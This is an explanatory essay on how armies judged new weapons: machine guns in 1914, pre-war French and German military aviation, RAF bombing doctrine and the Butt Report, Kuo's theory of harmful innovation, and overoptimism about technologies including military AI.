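Cornish finds that all the major combatants of 1914 had given their units similar numbers of machine guns. Many British writers have claimed otherwise. The Western Front Association's *The Evolution Of The Machine-Gun*, for example, gives a German infantry battalion six guns and a British battalion two. But those six guns belonged to a regiment of three battalions, so Germany also had two guns per battalion. The exceptions were the Jäger (light infantry) battalions, which had their own machine-gun companies. The military history website Weapons and Warfare gives the fullest account of how many guns different units had.

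| Army | Official issue | How the army used the guns |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 6 per regiment of three battalions | As one company under the regimental commander |
| Britain | 2 per battalion | As a section within each battalion |
| France | 2 per battalion | One at a time, in case both failed |
| Russia | 8 per regiment | As one company, though the army was 833 guns short |
| Italy (entered the war in 1915) | 2 per regiment of three or four battalions | The elite Alpini had 2 per battalion |

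Germany's advantage was that a regimental commander could put all six machine guns, each with a specialist crew, where he needed them most. German regulations encouraged officers to concentrate their fire, and treated it as a mistake to move the guns within 800 metres of the enemy if they could support the infantry from further back. On 26 August 1914, near Tannenberg in East Prussia, one regiment's six guns broke up a Russian counter-attack. British battalions, by contrast, kept their guns at headquarters and scattered the crews among the other soldiers until October 1913, according to vickersmg.blog's *Machine Gun Section of the British Expeditionary Force, Great War*.

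Because Allied soldiers met German machine guns in groups, they assumed there were a great many of them. A British handbook of 1917, quoted in Small Arms Defense Journal, repeated a claim that Germany had started the war with some 50,000 machine guns and called it "highly probable". Russia, whose official scale of issue was the highest of any army, had about 5,000.

The French had less use for machine guns because they relied on their 75 mm field gun. Four of these field guns could fire 10,000 shrapnel balls a minute, ten times as many projectiles as four machine guns. French machine guns were also air-cooled and unreliable. In tests of the Hotchkiss type, the barrel expanded so much after three or four minutes of continuous fire that it no longer gripped the bullets properly.

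### What the war added

On 26 September 1915, at Loos in northern France, two British divisions of wartime volunteers advanced against German machine guns that opened fire at 1,400 metres. The Western Front Association puts their casualties at about 8,000 men, or half their strength. Disasters like this gave the machine gun its reputation, but artillery caused most of the war's deaths. The number of men killed by machine guns is unknown because the medical figures count machine-gun and rifle bullets together.

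By then British officers at the front were already grouping their guns informally. Major C. D. Baker-Carr, who ran a machine-gun school in France, had suggested in March 1915 that each brigade should have a machine-gun company, as vickersmg.blog's *Machine Gun Company (Great War)* records. He and his colleague George Lindsay later proposed a whole corps. Baker-Carr remembered finding the proposal in a file marked "no further interest", on its way to storage in Le Havre. It is unclear who persuaded the War Office. According to its own papers, the idea came from the director of military training, who mainly wanted a more efficient way to replace trained gunners.

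Lord Kitchener, the war minister, signed the royal warrant creating the Machine Gun Corps on 14 October 1915. The army took the Vickers guns from the battalions and grouped them in brigade companies, which had sixteen guns each by mid-1916. Battalions received lighter Lewis guns in exchange, and some resented the swap. When the Guards Division went into the line near Neuve Chapelle in November 1915 and found no Vickers guns in the front trench, a commanding officer protested until he got two.

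With its experts in one corps, the army developed the machine-gun barrage. A bullet fired at long range follows a curved path, so a gun can hit targets behind a hill or fire over the heads of friendly troops. Gunners worked out the angle and direction from accurate maps, and groups of guns fired together on areas plotted in advance. At Vimy and Messines in 1917, these barrages added to the artillery's fire in front of the attacking infantry. When the infantry sent up flares to signal a counter-attack, the guns swept the ground the enemy had to cross. Applin, who had tried out overhead and indirect fire in South Africa in 1904, planned the barrage at Messines.

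The other major change was giving automatic weapons to small units. By 1916 British and French platoons, of a few dozen men each, had light machine guns they could carry into an attack to pin down the defenders, so they could fight their way forward on their own. Germany followed in early 1917 with a lighter version of its Maxim gun, which became the most common German machine gun.

The Germans had 3.5 machine guns per kilometre of front on the Marne in 1914 and 31.5 in the same area in 1918. The 1914 figure is low partly because the German divisions there had, on average, only fifteen of their allotted twenty-four guns. Even so, no army before the war had planned for anything like the 1918 figure, so they all underestimated how many guns they would need.

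Every major power misjudged the machine gun, though this was a smaller mistake than refusing it. The German high command drew the wrong lesson from France's misuse of the mitrailleuse and lost perhaps twenty years as a result. But the machine gun is best described as a case of armies buying a new weapon and using it in the old way. France used the mitrailleuse as if it were a cannon, and Britain gave each battalion two Maxims as a small addition to its rifles. Britain did not form the Machine Gun Corps until twenty-eight years after it bought its first Maxim.

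## How did armies judge the aeroplane before 1914?

The French army paid for research into powered flight before anyone had achieved it, and by 1911 it had far more aeroplanes than Germany. This record contradicts the common claim that generals could not recognise an important weapon. People who make that claim often repeat a remark by Ferdinand Foch, who commanded the Allied armies in 1918 and supposedly said before the war that aeroplanes were useless to an army. France lost most of its lead in less than three years, but for reasons that had little to do with doubts about the aeroplane's usefulness.

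### The remark attributed to Foch

Sources differ on the wording and date of Ferdinand Foch's remark about aircraft. House (2019), in *Three-dimensional Warfare*, a study of military flying up to 1915, quotes it as "interesting toys, but of no military value", dates it to 1913 and adds "if true". WW1HA's *The First Air War* says Foch called aviation fine as a sport but worthless in war, and dates the remark to 1911. *Frases de Ferdinand Foch*, a collection of quotations on citacoes.in, cites only a 1998 popular book about time for the "toys" version.

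In the most specific version, Foch is talking to Robert de Beauplan of the newspaper *Le Matin* during the army's manoeuvres in Picardy in September 1910. The paper had organised an air race a few weeks earlier, and Foch says that all this is sport and that its value to the army is zero. The source given is an edition of Marc Bloch's book about the fall of France in 1940. This version is the most believable of the three because it names the listener and the occasion, but the evidence is still thin.

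If Foch did say it in 1910, he was partly right. According to *Le Grand Concours d'Aviation Militaire de Reims 1911*, French commanders concluded from the same manoeuvres that manufacturers were building aeroplanes for sport. These aeroplanes could already observe for the artillery but were unsuitable for some other military work.

Foch's opinion also mattered less then than it would later. He headed the staff college for four years from 1907, according to Theatrum Belli's *Ferdinand Foch, maréchal de France*, while other officers were buying the aeroplanes. Villatoux (1997), in *Joffre*, a study based on French military archives, calls the high command's hostility to aviation a myth.

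### How France got ahead

From 1892 to 1894 the French war ministry gave the engineer Clément Ader 550,000 francs to develop a flying machine that could carry passengers or explosives. He had no engine that was both light and powerful enough, and the ministry gave up in 1898.

Another French engineer, Léon Levavasseur, calculated that an aeroplane engine should weigh about one kilogram per horsepower. In 1904 the war minister, General Louis André, met him and agreed to fund his work in secret. Levavasseur's Antoinette engine came close, at 1.25 kilograms, and Britain's first army aeroplane could not get off the ground until its builders bought one. In October 1908 Henri Farman flew 30 kilometres across country to Reims, which showed soldiers that an aeroplane could scout and report back.

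The French ministry set demanding requirements for an aeroplane. *Naissance et affirmation de l'aéronautique militaire française* (Vincent, 2020) describes a mission it sent to the Wright brothers in 1906. The ministry wanted an aircraft that could take off unaided and carry two people for 50 kilometres at a height of 300 metres. The Wrights could not supply one, so there was no sale.

In September 1909, after an air show at Reims, General Pierre Roques, the French army's director of engineering, ordered five aeroplanes. For manoeuvres in Picardy a year later, he provided four for each side and two for the umpires. The pilots scouted at short and long range and carried dispatches well enough to alarm the other great powers.

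On 22 October 1910 Roques became head of a new inspectorate of military aviation. House calls this the world's first military air force, less than seven years after the Wrights' first flight. The US Army could also claim to have been first. *Looking Skyward* (Machoian, 2004) records that the Army's Signal Corps had set up an Aeronautical Division in August 1907, though the division began with balloons.

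Roques argued that aeroplanes were now as indispensable as cannon and rifles, and that an army that refused to accept this willingly would be forced to. A longer version of the passage, which asoublies1418.fr prints under the manoeuvres of autumn 1911, adds that delaying the expense would not reduce it. The French army ordered 208 aeroplanes in 1910 and 1911 and had received 157 by the end of 1911. Lieutenant Ralph Glyn, a British officer, reported in October 1911 that the Germans believed aeroplanes had made the French army at least twenty per cent more efficient.

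Roques wanted to avoid a debate about doctrine and expected manoeuvres to show over time what aeroplanes were good for. This was sensible while the machines were changing every year, but it left open which branch of the army would decide.

### The quarrel over who owned the aeroplane

The artillery wanted a stable aircraft that would stay near the guns while an observer corrected their fire. The engineers, who traditionally handled reconnaissance, wanted aircraft that flew faster, higher and further. Staff officers at the war ministry proposed a compromise that let each branch keep the type it needed. Roques objected, and eventually won control of all military aviation. He soon announced a 300-kilometre speed trial to find the best long-range, three-seat aircraft, and spotting for the artillery became a lower priority.

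Roques left to command an infantry division in April 1912. After another political fight, an artillery officer, General Bernard, took over and reversed the policy. On the advice of Colonel Estienne, the artillery's main advocate of aircraft, Bernard insisted on armoured aeroplanes that could survive ground fire. Existing engines were too weak to carry the armour. While manufacturers worked on the problem, production of the existing types slowed markedly. House blames the feud for this slump and for the lack of a settled doctrine when war began.

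Villatoux's account suggests that the demand for armoured aeroplanes was more than one branch's whim. General Joseph Joffre, chief of the general staff from 1911, directed the manoeuvres of 1912, in which 48 aircraft took part. He concluded that crews could see little from above 700 or 800 metres, so they would have to fly low, where infantry could shoot at them. Joffre himself signed the April 1913 report that called for armour. He expected prototypes that October and deliveries from July 1914, but manufacturers were still offering prototypes in June 1914. The army chose to wait for armoured aeroplanes when it could have bought more of the existing ones, and the war began before the armoured ones were ready.

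The two accounts also disagree about when aviation became independent of the engineers. House credits Roques and dates the change to the autumn of 1912, although Roques had left the job by then. Villatoux credits Joffre and dates the separate directorate to 20 November 1913. Either way, France changed how it organised aviation and which aircraft it wanted at almost the same time, shortly before the First World War.

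Some of the enthusiasm was also shallow. Georges Bellenger, who led a squadron in the 1912 manoeuvres, recalled that headquarters staffs talked learnedly about using aircraft for artillery spotting, reconnaissance, combat and bombing, but did nothing to make any of it happen.

### How Germany caught up

Germany had invested in airships, which was a reasonable choice at the time. In 1907 one of Count Zeppelin's airships flew 350 kilometres in under eight hours, more than ten times as far as Farman's celebrated flight of the following year. The German war ministry turned down a proposal to buy aeroplanes from the Wrights because the price was too high. It decided to wait until private companies had built a good aeroplane.

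By the end of 1911 the German army had only about 30 aeroplanes. The reports from Picardy and a war scare over Morocco that year had worried Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff and nephew of the Moltke who beat Austria in 1866. He asked for 112 more, but the war ministry bought only 34. The first results were poor. In an exercise in August 1912, one side's aircraft never appeared and the other side had eight engine failures before getting near the enemy.

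Moltke kept pressing for aeroplanes, and in December 1912 he demanded at least 324 by 1 April 1914, citing reports from two artillery inspectors that aircraft would greatly help officers direct their guns. By the end of 1913 the army had procured 628, including trainers. 1914-1918-online's *Reconnaissance and Observation* (2018) reports that German spending on aeroplanes grew eighty-six-fold between 1910 and 1914. Waiting had not done lasting harm, because German companies had been learning to build aeroplanes, partly by making French designs under licence.

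Moltke also settled which branch would control aviation, a question that divided the French. He put it under the inspectorate of military communications rather than the artillery or the engineers. Airships would scout at long range for the supreme command. Each regular army corps would have six aeroplanes of its own for nearby reconnaissance and artillery spotting.

This fits Stephen Rosen's theory that new ways of fighting need senior sponsors, but France also had one in Joffre, who chaired a new high-level aviation commission from January 1913. Moltke's particular contribution was to decide early which headquarters would get the aircraft and how they would use them.

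### How many aircraft each side had in August 1914

House, 1914-1918-online and the Air & Space Forces Association's *The Influence of Airpower on the Marne* (2011) each give a different pair of totals for the start of the war.

| Source | France | Germany | Germans per French aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | 138 | 220 | 1.6 |
| 1914-1918-online | about 141 | about 295 | 2.1 |
| Air & Space Forces Association | 160 | 246 | 1.5 |

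House's figures are for aircraft mobilised with the field armies. The French total is exactly 23 squadrons of six. Germany's 33 squadrons of six would make 198, and the other aircraft in House's German total were presumably spares. 1914-1918-online has almost the same French total, so the two sources disagree mainly about Germany. Its German figure of 295 probably includes aircraft outside the field squadrons, although the article does not explain the count. A picture caption in the same article gives 300 for each country, which makes sense only if it counts every French aeroplane, not just those at the front.

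Germany is well ahead of France in usable aircraft in all three pairs of figures in the table. France may have owned as many aeroplanes in total, but fewer were ready to go to war with the armies.

### Who received the reports

The French gave their squadrons to army commanders, each of whom directed several corps. House finds no formal instructions for using them, and General de Castelnau, who commanded the Second Army, complained that the new arm had no written doctrine. But Villatoux quotes an instruction that Joffre signed on 1 April 1914, covering the period when the armies were assembling. Airmen were to find where enemy troops were leaving their trains, follow the columns along the roads and work out how wide the deployment was. France therefore had some written guidance for the days before a battle, but apparently much less for the battle itself.

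On 22 August the French Fourth Army marched north into the Ardennes forest and ran into the German Fourth Army. The French commander, General de Langle de Cary, kept all twelve of his aircraft under his own control. His opponent, Duke Albrecht of Württemberg, kept six and left another eighteen with his three regular corps. Fog stopped all flying until about nine in the morning. By noon Albrecht had reports of French columns threatening to get round his right flank, and he ordered his corps to stop them.

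Until 16:45 that day, de Langle believed that his left wing was advancing well, although one of his corps there was close to a rout. Only one report from his airmen that day survives in the archive. The pilot took off at about 16:30 and landed two hours later. He flew at 1,400 metres, above cloud and mist, and thought one area was empty when it held at least 3,000 German troops.

House blames French command arrangements for much of this. German corps often had landing strips in fields beside their headquarters, while French airmen used army aerodromes that could be many kilometres away. That distance alone would have delayed French reports. But the comparison is rough, because a single surviving report does not prove there was only one flight. The Germans had also learned to hide when they heard or saw an aircraft, using the woods and villages that were plentiful in the Ardennes.

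In more open country, French reconnaissance could work well. On 25 August, Castelnau ordered a counter-attack only after his airmen confirmed that the Germans were still marching south of Nancy. 1914-1918-online makes a stronger claim than House would, that aircraft kept commanders on both sides accurately informed in the opening weeks.

Some officers did not believe the airmen. Colonel Duchêne, Foch's chief of staff, reputedly told Captain Armengaud, one of Castelnau's best pilots, "I find your reports ridiculous." If he did, the remark reflects worse on Foch's headquarters than the famous quotation does, because by then airmen were reporting on a real enemy.

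### Reconnaissance before the Marne

The British flew their first reconnaissance missions on 19 August. Both pilots landed to ask local people for information. Three days later Captain Charlton and Lieutenant Wadham also landed to ask, near Grammont in Belgium, where a mayor told them that German troops were passing through the next town. They took off again and found what looked like an entire corps marching towards the British army.

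Field Marshal Sir John French, the British commander, believed them. He could not act freely because he had to support the French army beside him, but the warning helped him deploy his two corps around Mons before the Germans attacked.

On 31 August the German First Army, on the outer edge of the advance through Belgium and northern France, turned south-east, which took it past the east side of Paris and exposed its flank. Six British airmen noticed the turn, as did Louis Breguet, an aircraft manufacturer serving as an enlisted pilot and flying a machine of his own design. The French command was slow to accept Breguet's report, and two more French aircraft had to confirm it. The Allies attacked on 6 September, and after four days of fighting on the Marne the Germans retreated about 40 miles.

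The Air & Space Forces Association attributes the French delay to a high command that dismissed aviation "from Gen. Ferdinand Foch down", although Joffre was the commander-in-chief and Foch had started the war in charge of one corps. The article also suggests that Germany might have won the war in 1914 if the Allies had had no aircraft. That is possible, but aircraft were not the only source of the news. A French colonel whom Villatoux quotes credits many partial reports from both airmen and cavalry patrols, though he says the airmen, especially those based around Paris, played the leading part.

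In the east, German commanders used aircraft to follow the Russian armies before and during the German victory at Tannenberg, while the Russians relied on cavalry. An aircraft could search an area and report within an hour or two, but a cavalry report might take a day or two to reach headquarters.

The French army quickly corrected its neglect of artillery spotting. On 8 September, near Triaucourt, French gunners destroyed half the guns of a German corps while airmen corrected their aim. Two days later Joffre told his armies to learn from it. On 10 November he signed an order that divided the squadrons by task. Each corps would have aircraft for reconnaissance, photography and artillery spotting, much as Moltke had arranged before the war. Other squadrons would specialise in bombing or in attacking enemy aircraft. The order came five years and two months after Roques had ordered the army's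 first five aeroplanes, a far shorter lag than Britain's with the machine gun.

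## When does embracing a new weapon make a military weaker?

Between the world wars, the leaders of Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) believed that bombers could win a war almost by themselves. In August 1941, nearly two years into the Second World War, a British civil servant compared bomber crews' reports with photographs from their aircraft and found that only about one bomber in five came within five miles of its target. The RAF had organised itself around the bomber for twenty years, so it could not blame this failure on reluctance to adopt a new weapon.

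### How the RAF came to believe in bombing

Britain created the RAF in 1918, after German air raids on London caused a public outcry. Hugh Trenchard, who headed it from 1919 to 1929, began with modest claims. In August 1919 he wrote that the war had ended before anyone could draw "sure deductions" about the value of independent air operations (Robertson, 1998, *The Development of Royal Air Force Strategic Bombing Doctrine between the Wars*).

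Trenchard soon had to defend the RAF's existence. The army and navy wanted their aircraft back, and the government had told all three services to assume there would be no major war for ten years. Ministers would have found it harder to abolish an air force that could win a war alone than to divide up one that only helped soldiers and sailors. Robertson finds that Trenchard's claims for the bomber grew more extreme as he kept having to defend the service.

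By July 1923 he was telling his staff that in a bombing duel the French "would probably squeal before we did". Murray, in *The Prewar Development of British and American Doctrine and Airpower*, also quotes a March 1924 memorandum from the Air Staff, the RAF's planning headquarters. In it, the Air Staff conceded that military history seemed to favour attacking the enemy's airfields first, but was still "convinced" that bombers should attack the enemy's country from the first day.

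In the 1920s the RAF policed the empire by bombing rebellious tribes in the Middle East and elsewhere, which cost less than sending troops. This seemed to prove Trenchard right, but the tribes had no aircraft and could hardly retaliate, so the campaigns were a poor guide to a war against France or Germany.

The belief in bombing was more reasonable in 1925 than in 1939. Bombers of the 1920s could often outrun fighters, and without radar a defender had little chance of finding them in time. Radar and faster fighters changed this in the late 1930s, but the RAF's doctrine stayed much the same.

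### What the RAF did not test

A bomber crew has to find the target, survive the defences and hit what it aims at. The RAF held large exercises between 1927 and 1935, but Robertson argues that their design tended to confirm what the Air Staff already believed. To enter the RAF's staff college, officers also had to pass an examination in which examiners repeatedly asked about the correct policy for the service and looked for one answer, an offensive against enemy morale.

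The RAF had early warning that crews would struggle to find their targets. In September 1917 Lord Tiverton, a naval airman, reported that five squadrons could easily set out for one target and only one reach it, while the other four bombed four different villages "in the honest belief" that they had found the right place. Arthur Tedder, later one of Britain's most successful air commanders, replied "You tell me!" when somebody asked him in the late 1920s how crews would find their targets.

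A 1937 trial showed that hitting a target was difficult even when crews knew where it was. The RAF parked 30 obsolete aircraft inside a circle 1,000 yards across, and Bomber Command attacked them for a week from high and low level. According to Murray, the bombers destroyed two aircraft, damaged eleven beyond repair, caused repairable damage to six and missed the other eleven.

For years the Air Ministry assumed that a pilot could navigate a heavy bomber while flying it. During two years in the late 1930s, Bomber Command's pilots made 478 forced landings because they were lost. In 1938 its crews flew about 148,000 hours by day and fewer than 15,000 by night. In May 1939 one senior commander reported that navigators flying above cloud in daylight, working from their speed, heading and time in the air, could expect to get within about fifty miles of the target.

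Sir Edgar Ludlow-Hewitt, who took charge of Bomber Command in 1937, kept telling the Air Ministry about such problems. In July 1939 he wrote that his gunners had "no real confidence" in their ability to use their equipment in war. But many of the RAF's war plans still assumed that bombers could fight their way to Germany in daylight without fighter escorts.

In 1934, a committee first suggested a unit for bombing experiments. The Air Ministry agreed in 1938, after Ludlow-Hewitt wrote to request one. It then failed to find a practice range of 25 square miles that the civilian authorities would accept. The unit opened in 1940 and achieved little, because by then crews were learning from the war.

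The same service did much better with air defence. Sir Henry Tizard, a scientist who advised the Air Ministry, chaired one committee on defending against bombers and another on using them. The defence committee could test its ideas with a working fighter unit, and Sir Hugh Dowding of Fighter Command pushed the work forward. By the outbreak of war they had nearly solved the problem of getting enough warning of a raid. The bombing committee had no direct link with Bomber Command, and in November 1938 Tizard complained that nobody seemed anxious to have its advice.

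This comparison is a little unfair to Bomber Command. In peacetime the RAF could practise the short flights over friendly territory that fighters made, but it couldn't rehearse long night flights over a blacked-out Germany. Rapid expansion after 1934 also tied up experienced crews in training new ones. Still, Bomber Command could have learned much more than it did from flights over Britain.

Britain's faith in the bomber left fewer resources for other military needs. The Air Staff considered air attacks in direct support of soldiers a misuse of aircraft, and in 1939 the RAF had neither the planes nor the training for them. In 1938 the chiefs of the three services also turned down parachute troops, arguing that carrying them would take aircraft away from bombing. Murray credits Neville Chamberlain's government with forcing the Air Ministry to spend more on air defence, largely because fighters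 were cheaper than bombers.

### The Butt Report

German fighters soon shot down so many bombers in daylight raids that Bomber Command switched to flying at night. Its crews reported that they had bombed their targets, and for a long time their superiors had little other evidence. By 1941 some bombers carried cameras. Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, asked David Bensusan-Butt, a civil servant in the War Cabinet secretariat, to examine the photographs.

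Butt examined 633 photographs from night raids in June and July 1941 and compared each one with the place the crew said it had bombed. He counted an attack as a success if the photograph showed a place within five miles of the target. A circle of that size covers nearly eighty square miles, which means many of the crews he counted as successful had bombed open fields.

| Crews who reported attacking the target | Share within five miles of it |
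|---|---|
| All | 1 in 3 |
| Over French ports | 2 in 3 |
| Over Germany as a whole | 1 in 4 |
| Over the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial area | 1 in 10 |
| Under a full moon | 2 in 5 |
| With no moon | 1 in 15 |

People quote the overall result as either one in three or one in five, depending on which crews they count. About a third of the bombers that took off never claimed to have attacked the target, because they had turned back, failed to find it or not returned. Suppose 90 bombers set out. About 60 crews report an attack, and 20 of those were within five miles of the target. That is one in three of the crews that reported an attack, and a little over one in five of all those sent.

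Butt himself pointed out that crews had taken nearly half the pictures before or after they dropped their bombs. Bomber Command's officers also objected that the photographs covered only about a tenth of the flights and that the weather had been bad. Air Vice-Marshal Saundby suggested that squadron commanders gave the cameras to the crews they trusted least. Sir Arthur Harris, who later ran Bomber Command, thought the commanders gave them to their best crews. Sir Richard Peirse, who ran it in 1941, could not believe the results, although he had estimated the previous October that on longer flights only one aircraft in five attacked its main target. A later study found that 49 per cent of the command's bombs in the year to May 1941 had fallen in open country.

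The report made navigation an urgent problem for the government. The Air Staff also proposed to aim at whole towns, which crews could find more easily than factories, and calculated how many bombers this would take. The planners based their calculation on the November 1940 raid on Coventry, when German bombers dropped about one ton of bombs for every 800 inhabitants. They assumed that six such raids would put a town beyond recovery, so they planned one a month for six months against each of 43 German towns, which had a combined population of 15 million.

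That came to 18,750 tons of bombs a month. They assumed only a quarter of the aircraft would attack the target, so the force would have to carry 75,000 tons. At three tons a bomber, this meant 25,000 flights a month. A squadron of sixteen could make 100, so Britain would need 250 squadrons, or 4,000 heavy bombers. Sir Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, told Churchill that such a force could break Germany in six months.

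The arithmetic was correct, but nobody knew whether German towns would react as the planners assumed. Churchill answered that the war so far had shown the effects of bombing to be "greatly exaggerated". He later reminded Portal that the government had provided 750,000 hospital beds (250,000 in his memoirs) for air-raid casualties and had never needed more than 6,000. Portal pointed out that Britain had already built its strategy and its factories' output around bombing. Britain also had few other ways to attack Germany in 1941, and Churchill kept the policy.

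Radio and radar aids later made British bombing far more accurate, so the RAF's leaders were most wrong about the bomber they had in 1939. They also trusted peacetime theory over the evidence from their own trials.

### How innovation can do harm

The RAF had a particular reason to overrate bombing, because its independence depended on bombing. Kendrick Kuo looks for a more general cause in his dissertation *Military Magic* and a 2022 article in *International Security*. He studies harmful innovation, a change that leaves a force less effective because it gives up proven capabilities for an unproven one.

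The trouble starts when a government asks more of a military service while giving it less money and fewer people. For example, it might promise to defend a new ally while cutting the army. Small improvements can't close the gap, so senior officers have a strong incentive to gamble on something radically new that might do far more for the money.

The service then has to pay for the new capability. Because its budget is already too small, it takes money, people and training time from older capabilities before it has good evidence that the new one works. In the next war, the service discovers that the new capability cannot do the job alone. The enemy exploits the gaps that the old capabilities used to fill, and combat units have to relearn older methods while fighting.

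Kuo's theory applies only when a military's commitments are growing and its resources are shrinking. A rich service could make the same bad bet but keep its older forces as insurance, while a poor service with few commitments could wait for better evidence.

Kuo's main example is the tank. Britain and Germany both created new armoured forces between the wars, so whether an army innovated cannot explain why their results differed. Britain had cut its army after 1918 while taking on new territories in the Middle East. It built armoured brigades almost entirely of tanks and expected them to fight with very little help. Germany combined tanks, infantry and artillery in the same formations, building on methods its army had developed by 1918.

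This difference hurt the British badly in the desert of Libya and Egypt, where the two armies fought from 1941. An anti-tank gun is small and easy to hide, but artillery can shell its crew and infantry can attack it on foot. Most British tanks of 1941 had a light gun that fired solid shot, which could pierce armour but did little to men in a trench. German commanders drew British tanks towards hidden guns, then sent their own tanks forward.

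The Italians did the same in November 1941, when a British armoured brigade charged their position at Bir el Gubi with hardly any infantry or artillery and lost dozens of tanks. British armour suffered heavy losses again at Gazala the following summer, and more than 30,000 men were captured when the port of Tobruk fell. The British began their attack at El Alamein that October with a huge artillery bombardment and sent infantry and engineers to clear a path for the tanks. This fits the last step of Kuo's theory well, because the army had gone back to methods it had used in 1918.

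The theory does not explain some results of the desert campaign. In the winter of 1940–41, a small British force destroyed a much larger Italian army. A year later, the British drove the Germans back and relieved Tobruk, despite losing many more tanks. Unreliable tanks and the transfer of experienced troops to Greece also hurt the British. The all-tank brigade is a good explanation for how British armour fought, but a weaker one for the course of the whole campaign.

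Germany is also an awkward comparison for Kuo. The Treaty of Versailles limited its army to 100,000 men and banned it from having tanks, so it too was very short of resources in the 1920s. His argument therefore depends on British commitments outgrowing British resources in a way that German commitments did not. The size of an army's commitments, unlike its budget, is a matter of judgement.

The interwar RAF, which *Military Magic* does not include among its three comparisons, only partly fits the theory. It was short of money, staked its future on one capability and neglected others. But Trenchard made his largest claims in the 1920s, when the government expected no major war, and he made them to protect the RAF from the army and navy. Rivalry between services can apparently lead a military to take the same gamble without much pressure from abroad.

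### Has the United States ever innovated badly?

The best objection to Kuo comes from Stephen Rosen, whose *Winning the Next War* (1991) is one of the most influential books on military innovation. Rosen looked for harmful innovations in the US military, but his "extensive and intensive search" found no clear-cut cases, so he left the subject out of the book. The American mistakes he did find were all failures to innovate. If he is right, failing to innovate has been a bigger danger to the United States than innovating badly.

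Kuo answers that scholars have mostly asked why a military did or did not innovate. They expected innovation to help, so they rarely checked whether it had. His *Military Magic* also examines how the U.S. Air Force and Navy prepared for strategic air warfare between 1945 and 1950, and how each then performed in the Korean War. Planners had been thinking about atomic attacks on the Soviet Union, but ground troops in Korea needed air support.

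His other American case is the Army's pentomic division. In the late 1950s the Army replaced the division's traditional regiments with five battle groups, which were meant to spread out on a nuclear battlefield and still fight. Within a few years it replaced that design with a more flexible one, the ROAD division. Most historians consider the pentomic division a failure, but it never fought a war, so nobody can measure the harm in battles lost.

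The disagreement is partly about how to classify a mistake. American airmen of the 1930s came to believe that bombers in tight formation could defend themselves. Murray quotes their position in 1935 that escort fighters would "neither be provided nor requested" unless experience proved them necessary. In October 1943 the Americans lost 60 of the 291 bombers they sent on one raid against Schweinfurt. This could be called a failure to innovate, because the airmen had not developed a long-range escort fighter, or a bad innovation, because they had built an air force around bombers that supposedly needed no escort. Rosen's search is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears. But Kuo also needs cases in which the new capability itself weakened the military, and Korea seems a better candidate than a division that never fought.

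### Why American officials expect too much

Kuo explains when a military is likely to gamble. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, published in the *Texas National Security Review*, asks why the people involved so often believe the gamble will pay off. It borrows Kuo's point about commitments outgrowing resources and says that this has often happened to US forces.

Some of the causes are psychological. People who plan a new project tend to imagine it going well and to ignore how long similar projects took, which is called the planning fallacy. They also hold on to first impressions, and in weapons programmes these are nearly always good, because nobody would have started a programme without some promising results. Finally, people demand less evidence for claims they like than for claims they don't, so they give a successful test more weight than a failed one.

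American military culture adds to this. Many Americans remember the Second World War as a victory for radar and the atomic bomb, although historians still argue about how much either contributed. The armed forces also prize a "can-do" attitude, which helps soldiers under fire but makes it awkward to say that a machine will not work. The Army spent at least $19 billion on the Future Combat System, a network of light vehicles, drones and sensors, before the government cancelled it. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, found that the program's managers had felt they should stay positive and not dwell on problems, to keep people motivated.

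General James Abrahamson, who directed President Reagan's programme to build a shield against Soviet missiles, said that "just about anything" was technically possible if people decided to do it. The programme cost tens of billions of dollars and never put a defensive weapon into service.

Organisations also reward optimism. The services compete for the same money, and a programme manager whose project loses its funding never gets to prove that it works. Managers may therefore exaggerate on purpose, which the article calls strategic misrepresentation. An outsider can't easily tell deliberate exaggeration from a sincere mistake, but both produce the same overconfident forecasts.

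The Navy's rail gun had many supporters, who expected it to hit targets more than 200 nautical miles away. A vice president at BAE Systems, a defence contractor, called it "innovative and game changing". Technical problems ended the project in 2021.

The airborne laser, a powerful chemical laser in a modified Boeing 747, failed for a simpler reason. It was meant to destroy enemy missiles just after launch, which, as defence secretary Robert Gates pointed out, required a fleet of 747s "circling slowly inside enemy air space" until a missile was fired. Sheila Widnall, a former secretary of the Air Force, thought the laser might belong in the same league as the atomic bomb, the satellite, the jet engine, stealth and the microchip. The programme ended in December 2011.

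Everything on Widnall's list turned out to be important, so enthusiasm alone doesn't show that a weapon will fail. Most of the article's examples are disappointing projects, so they can't be used to estimate how often American optimism is wrong. The rail gun and the laser also don't count as harmful innovations in Kuo's sense. They wasted money, but the United States cancelled both before it had reorganised its forces around them.

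Amara's rule of thumb is that people expect too much of a new technology in the short run and too little in the long run. Early forecasts focus on the most obvious use, which may be the hardest to achieve or the least valuable. Kathleen Hicks, a former deputy defence secretary, gives the example of electricity. Its obvious military use would have been to electrocute enemy soldiers, but it became far more valuable in radios, radar and guided weapons.

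The article treats AI separately because AI can improve many existing systems, much as the shipping container made existing ships, cranes and lorries more useful. New defence companies argue that they can therefore improve weapons within weeks by updating software, without rebuilding the hardware. They often cite Ukraine's cheap drones, which made its artillery more effective. Critics reply that Ukraine also depended on Western intelligence, steady supplies and skilled operators. Security rules and testing could also slow the updates.

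Some military AI already works well. It helps American early-warning satellites detect missiles sooner and track them longer, and helps one fighter aircraft identify enemy radars. The Air Force's PANDA system monitors thousands of components on more than 3,000 aircraft and predicts which will fail, so mechanics can replace them before they do.

The programs failed in conditions unlike those in their training. One experimental program learned to recognise a missile from images of a single missile seen at an angle. When testers showed it several missiles from almost directly above, it was right only about 25 per cent of the time, yet it reported 90 per cent confidence in its wrong answers. The software for the Ripsaw robotic tank marked a tree the same way it had just marked a person. In another trial, a system trained on human movement failed to detect a squad of marines who hid under cardboard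 boxes, carried a small tree or somersaulted for more than 1,000 feet.

These programs were much narrower than the leading models of 2026, so their error rates are a poor guide to what AI can do now. The missile program is still a useful warning, because users could not tell from its confidence scores that it was failing.

The article recommends that the Pentagon fund new technology in stages, as each project passes technical tests, and have independent experts look for weaknesses from the start. It also recommends that a project's supporters say in advance when they expect results.

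## Which theories explain who adopts a new weapon, and who uses it well?

Kuo's theory concerns militaries that have already decided to gamble on something new. Political scientists have spent much longer studying the earlier question of why a military would change how it fights at all. The modern debate began with Barry Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984). *Military Innovation Studies* (Griffin 2017), a survey of this research, reports that scholars often call Posen the father of the field. Most theories since 1984 explain who adopts a new weapon or method, and far fewer explain who fights well with it.

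### Ministers or generals

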